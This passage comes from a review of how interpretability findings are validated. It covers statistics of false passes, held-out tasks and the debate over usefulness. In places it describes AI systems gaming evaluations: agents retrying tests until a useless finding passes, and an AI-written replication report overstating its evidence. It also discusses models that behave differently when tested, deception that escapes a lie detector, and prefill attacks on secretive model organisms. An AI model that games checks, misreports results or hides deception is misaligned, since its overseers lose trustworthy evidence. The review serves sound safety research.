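| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
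| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, would different activations have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in that case | The same is true of other prompts |

Classification tasks give evidence of association, and steering and unlearning give evidence about the effects of interventions. None of them shows that the model itself uses a direction to represent the concept in the label. According to Joshi and colleagues, successful steering identifies a "control handle", which may mix several concepts or be one of many directions that work equally well.

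Suppose a model can refuse through either of two circuits. Activating one makes the model refuse, so a finding about that circuit passes a steering test. But calling it "the refusal circuit" would be misleading, because the model can still refuse through the other circuit when this one is switched off.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the findings.

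Some tasks provide better evidence about individual features than others. A linear classifier that uses a dictionary of features gives each text the score *w* · *z*, where *z* lists the feature strengths and *w* lists the weights. Now mix the features together with any invertible matrix *A*, and adjust the weights to compensate:

$$(A^{-\top} w)\cdot(Az) = w^{\top}A^{-1}A\,z = w\cdot z$$

A classifier that uses many features can score exactly the same when those features are replaced with mixtures of them. For example, if *z₁* measures refunds and *z₂* measures train travel, they can be replaced with *u₁* = *z₁* + *z₂* and *u₂* = *z₁* − *z₂*. Neither mixture measures refunds alone, but half their sum is *z₁*, so a classifier can detect refunds just as well from the mixtures. Successful classification with many features therefore can't show that each feature has its own meaning. Joshi and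 colleagues suggest that steering needs only the right group of directions, whereas editing a piece of knowledge needs the right individual ones. By that reasoning, a successful edit is better evidence for a feature's label than a successful classifier.

A finding can also pass without reflecting anything the model has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an older language model, BERT, with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success.

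The paper supports judging explanations by their usefulness, but warns that a usefulness benchmark can "still return dead salmons" without a control. It recommends applying the same method to scrambled versions of the model. If the real model scores higher than all of *B* scrambled versions, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Some kinds of scrambling, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take little compute.

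### Can a true finding fail?

A correct finding can fail the test because the baseline leaves almost no room for improvement. The linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar harmful requests, so even a perfect description of how the model represents harm could hardly have beaten it. A correct finding can also fail because its user doesn't use it well. Three SAE features were almost enough to answer the question in Qwen3-14B's audits, but they improved those audits by only 2 points.

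A finding may also have no suitable task yet. Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they noticed they were being tested, but Google DeepMind says that nobody had observed more than minor cases before 2025. Until then, a correct account of how a model represents being tested would have helped with almost no task. The team also says that models may someday reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and that detecting deception in that reasoning would be extremely important. But nobody knows what such models will look like, so the team thinks it is usually better to wait than to invent a poor task now.

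A finding can also be true but unimportant. Nanda treats truth and usefulness as separate requirements. An objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves, but it also needs to be connected to a goal they care about.

Passing a test can be stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose 40% of true findings pass a test and 10% of false ones do. If a finding has a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a pass raises the chance to 80%, but a failure only lowers it to 40%. The failure counts for less because most true findings fail this test too.

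### What happens when 1,000 findings take the test?

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings, of which 100 are useful. If the test has 80% power, 80 of the useful findings pass. If it has a 5% false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 useless findings also pass. Of the 125 findings that pass, 36% are therefore useless. The share is this high, despite each useless finding's small chance of passing, because there were nine times as many useless findings as useful ones.

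If *π* is the share of findings that are useful, *α* is the false-positive rate and *P* is the power, the share of passes that are false is:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi P}$$

The result depends heavily on *π*, which nobody knows in practice:

| Useful findings in 1,000 | Useful ones that pass | Useless ones that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |
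| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |

So if an AI system produces more findings by being less selective, a pass becomes less trustworthy even though the test hasn't changed. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising the test's power. With 100 useful findings, perfect power would only reduce the share of passes that are false from 36% to 31%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would reduce it to 10%.

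A second independent test with the same error rates helps much more. Of the 125 findings that passed the first test, 64 of the 80 useful ones and about two of the 45 useless ones would pass the second, so only about 3% of the remaining findings would be useless. However, 36 of the original 100 useful findings would have failed one of the two tests. The second test also takes relatively little work, because it is run on only 125 findings.

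A second test helps only if a useless finding that passed the first by luck is no more likely to pass again than any other useless finding. If the shop tests its refund features twice on the same 200 emails, the lucky ones will mostly pass both times. Two tests that share a weak baseline have the same problem.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, suggests that they develop methods for checking circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons. Standard corrections for multiple tests, such as Holm's, already help, but they require knowing how many tests were run, which is harder when an agent runs them.

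### What if the agent can try again?

An agent whose finding fails can reword the label, switch to a similar feature, change the steering strength, and run the test again. If each attempt gives a useless finding an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that it passes at least once in *k* attempts is:

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

With the same 1,000 findings, retries have this effect:

| Attempts allowed | Useful findings that pass | Useless findings that pass | Share of passes that are false |
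|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 78% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 85% |

Real attempts on the same data are not independent, which slows the increase. But an agent that sees its score can keep whatever changes raised it, which leads to a pass more efficiently than trying at random. In the *Pando* experiments, Claude Code tried 78 variants of its method. At a 5% false-positive rate, about four of 78 useless variants would pass by chance.

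The agent's own report may not reveal the problem. When Bai and colleagues checked whether conclusions in interpretability research matched the results, the most common fault was a missing test of statistical significance. According to the report on one replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the evidence "strongly supports" the claim, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%.

The remedy is to hold back a task the agent has never seen and use it only once. Suppose each finding had ten attempts, so 461 passed, of which 100 were useful and 361 useless. A fresh task with the original error rates would pass 80 of the useful findings and about 18 of the useless ones, cutting the share of passing findings that are useless from 78% to 18%. If the agent learns the result and revises its finding, that task is no longer fresh, and the next check needs a new one.

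*Mechanist* (2026), which introduces an AI system for interpretability experiments, includes a related safeguard in its evaluation. The AI systems receive a claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and must design experiments to test it. Part of their grade depends on keeping training, validation and test data separate. But withholding the paper doesn't always make the task new to the model. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could recite parts of a published circuit from memory.

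### When the measure becomes the target

Testing on new examples guards against lucky passes, but it doesn't help if the task is a poor substitute for the real goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions, and on new examples of the same kind, but still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

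The team recommends regularly looking for ways the task could diverge from the goal, testing on different kinds of data, and replacing the task when it does diverge. Critics reply that this is good practice but not a method, since nobody can reliably tell when the task has diverged.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They want researchers to state in advance what would make success carry over. For example, they think SAE probes failed on altered data because the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over. This explanation suggests fixes such as adding examples in which two concepts vary separately. The approach is harder to apply to a concept like deception, because few people could list all the variations that matter.

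Another precaution is to judge a finding by a score that played no part in the search for it. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, researchers could safely tune the steering to stop the model suspecting a test, but tuning it to produce more misbehaviour would have made the misbehaviour rate meaningless. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model decline simple questions or invent answers to questions it would normally decline. Many directions could disrupt a model's answers this way if someone searched for them, but the team found this result more convincing because its search for the features took no account of whether the model declined questions.

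### Should usefulness be a requirement?

Google DeepMind wants researchers to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims at a nearly complete account of how a network works, by its results on tasks. They don't need a task from the start. They can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they found. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, Google DeepMind advises moving on.

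Researchers at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey work more loosely. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction that seemed to represent the character, which led to testable questions, such as whether holding that direction at a high value makes the model harder to trick. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have failed if it had started with a task. It attributes the Anthropic group's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

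The team also asks for different evidence from different kinds of work. It considers baselines crucial for a new method, because the claim is that the method works better than others. For an insight into a model, it mainly wants a correct prediction that wasn't obvious, provided that the insight matters for safety. Most AI-generated findings are claims about a model, so rejecting every feature label that can't beat a fine-tuned classifier would be stricter than the team proposes.

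Orgad and colleagues want usefulness to be a core criterion for the field, but not a condition that all work must meet immediately. They rate research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it has tested that action. Some valuable work scores low on both. For example, a 2021 paper described parts of a language model as a memory of keys and values. It recommended no particular action but influenced later research on where models store facts and how to edit those facts.

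*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) is stricter. Even the most basic tier of its framework for evaluating interpretation methods requires the information to be useful to particular people for a particular task. That tier also requires the AI system to capture real relationships in the data, so usefulness is necessary but not sufficient.

The best-known defence of research without a practical aim is Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to Google DeepMind based on a workshop talk. Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were making in 1600. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass to build a telescope, and showed Venice's senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, for which they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, without a practical reason, and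 discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that AI raises equally deep questions, such as what thinking is, and that researchers should pursue them even when they have no practical reason to.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity had a purpose, since he was hoping to shed light on a long-running dispute about the Earth's place in the universe. Bau agreed and revised the post. The story also includes something very like a downstream test, because the senators could check what the telescope showed them by waiting for the ships to arrive, before anyone had to trust it about Jupiter. This supports testing a tool where people can check its answers before relying on it where they can't, but it doesn't mean every observation has to be useful.

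Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is also reluctant to dismiss work early, having seen neural networks go from being mocked as a dead end to being central to AI. He adds that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption used it. Both examples are successes, so they don't show how often an unpromising field proves useful. Potts does want interpretability to produce more concrete improvements. He notes that when GPT-4o became extremely flattering, its developers found and fixed the problem without any publicly known help from analysing its internals.

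Bau and Potts mainly defend the freedom to choose what to study, which is compatible with a strict rule about which findings to rely on. A finding that fails a test, or has no test yet, can remain a hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly applies its statistical requirements to work that tests hypotheses but not to work that generates them. But there may be millions of AI-generated findings, and people have time to follow up only a few.

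*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal view by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, objects that usefulness may not last. Someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it works doesn't know why it works or when it will stop. The researcher expects many pragmatic AI safety methods to fail in the same way when models change, and argues that someone who understands a model has a better chance of seeing the failure coming.

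The post also argues that researchers can measure understanding directly, by replacing a model's real activations with ones predicted from the written explanations and checking whether the model still works. This is much more demanding than an ordinary label score, because errors in the explanations would damage the model's output. But the post says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so these measures can't yet separate good findings from bad ones. One commenter doubts that any person could fully understand a model containing so much detail, and sees little difference between the pragmatic approach and seeking only a partial understanding that makes answers more reliable.

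### Can a prediction be the task?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post by Yogesh, argues that improving a metric is not the same as understanding a model. The post imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen metric. It predicts that researchers who try to keep both will end up keeping only the second, because it is easier to read. They will do the extra work of studying a model's internals, get worse results than simpler methods that skip that work, and drop research that was teaching them something. Yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders could fail on both scoreboards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the autoencoder's description, and the description may mention reasoning that never took place.

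Google DeepMind answers that a prediction can serve as the task, as it did with the refusal direction. Researchers who think they understand a behaviour can also predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, or construct an input that will fool the model. Lee and colleagues hope that predictive claims will reveal a model's weaknesses before they cause problems.

In one project that Google DeepMind supervised, researchers turned a finding about understanding into a task. They compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. When the researchers wrote "Wait" for the ordinary model, it could reconsider fairly well. They concluded that the ordinary model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right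 times. If so, it should improve when something else decides the timing. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

A correct prediction is good evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would have got it wrong. Suppose two explanations seem equally likely, and the predicted result has a 90% chance under the first and an 80% chance under the second. Seeing that result raises the first explanation's probability from 50% to only 53%. If the result had a 10% chance under the second, the first explanation's probability would rise to 90%. The experiment with Gemma's randomNum mistake was informative because renaming the parameters should make little difference if the surrounding code causes the mistake.

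Using a prediction about how a model works as the task answers much of Yogesh's criticism, because such a prediction measures understanding and still has a definite score. The test still needs a baseline, because a language model that has never seen the finding might make the same prediction. Older Claude models did this when they guessed the causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found with an autoencoder. If the prediction is about the effect of an intervention, its success supports only a claim about that effect, not everything in the finding's description.

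### Present-day problems or planted ones?

Researchers also disagree about which tasks best substitute for problems in future AI systems. Google DeepMind prefers behaviour that occurs naturally in current leading models, such as cheating on tasks. It considers model organisms too artificial for open-ended exploration, because researchers may study quirks that exist only in the trained model. It still values auditing games and other work on model organisms, but expects these projects to make a stronger case for why the task matters.

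The argument for model organisms is that current models are also unlike future ones, which may be more aware of their situation, harder to evaluate, and possibly working against the people testing them. For example, prefilling, or writing the start of a model's reply for it, works well on current models, including several of the secretive ones in earlier audits, but a more capable model might notice that it didn't write those words. Researchers could study this now by training a model organism to know about prefill attacks, then checking whether prefilling still beats white-box tools. Experiments on ordinary models might give the opposite answer.

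People who prefer natural behaviour accept that a model organism can test a narrow question chosen in advance, but doubt that exploring one freely will reveal anything general. People who prefer model organisms largely share this doubt and want to use them mainly to compare methods.

The choice of task can decide whether a tool passes. Natural language autoencoders helped agents find the motive planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did not improve their performance when the task was to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. Neither result establishes how well the autoencoders would work on a future model with a motive of its own.
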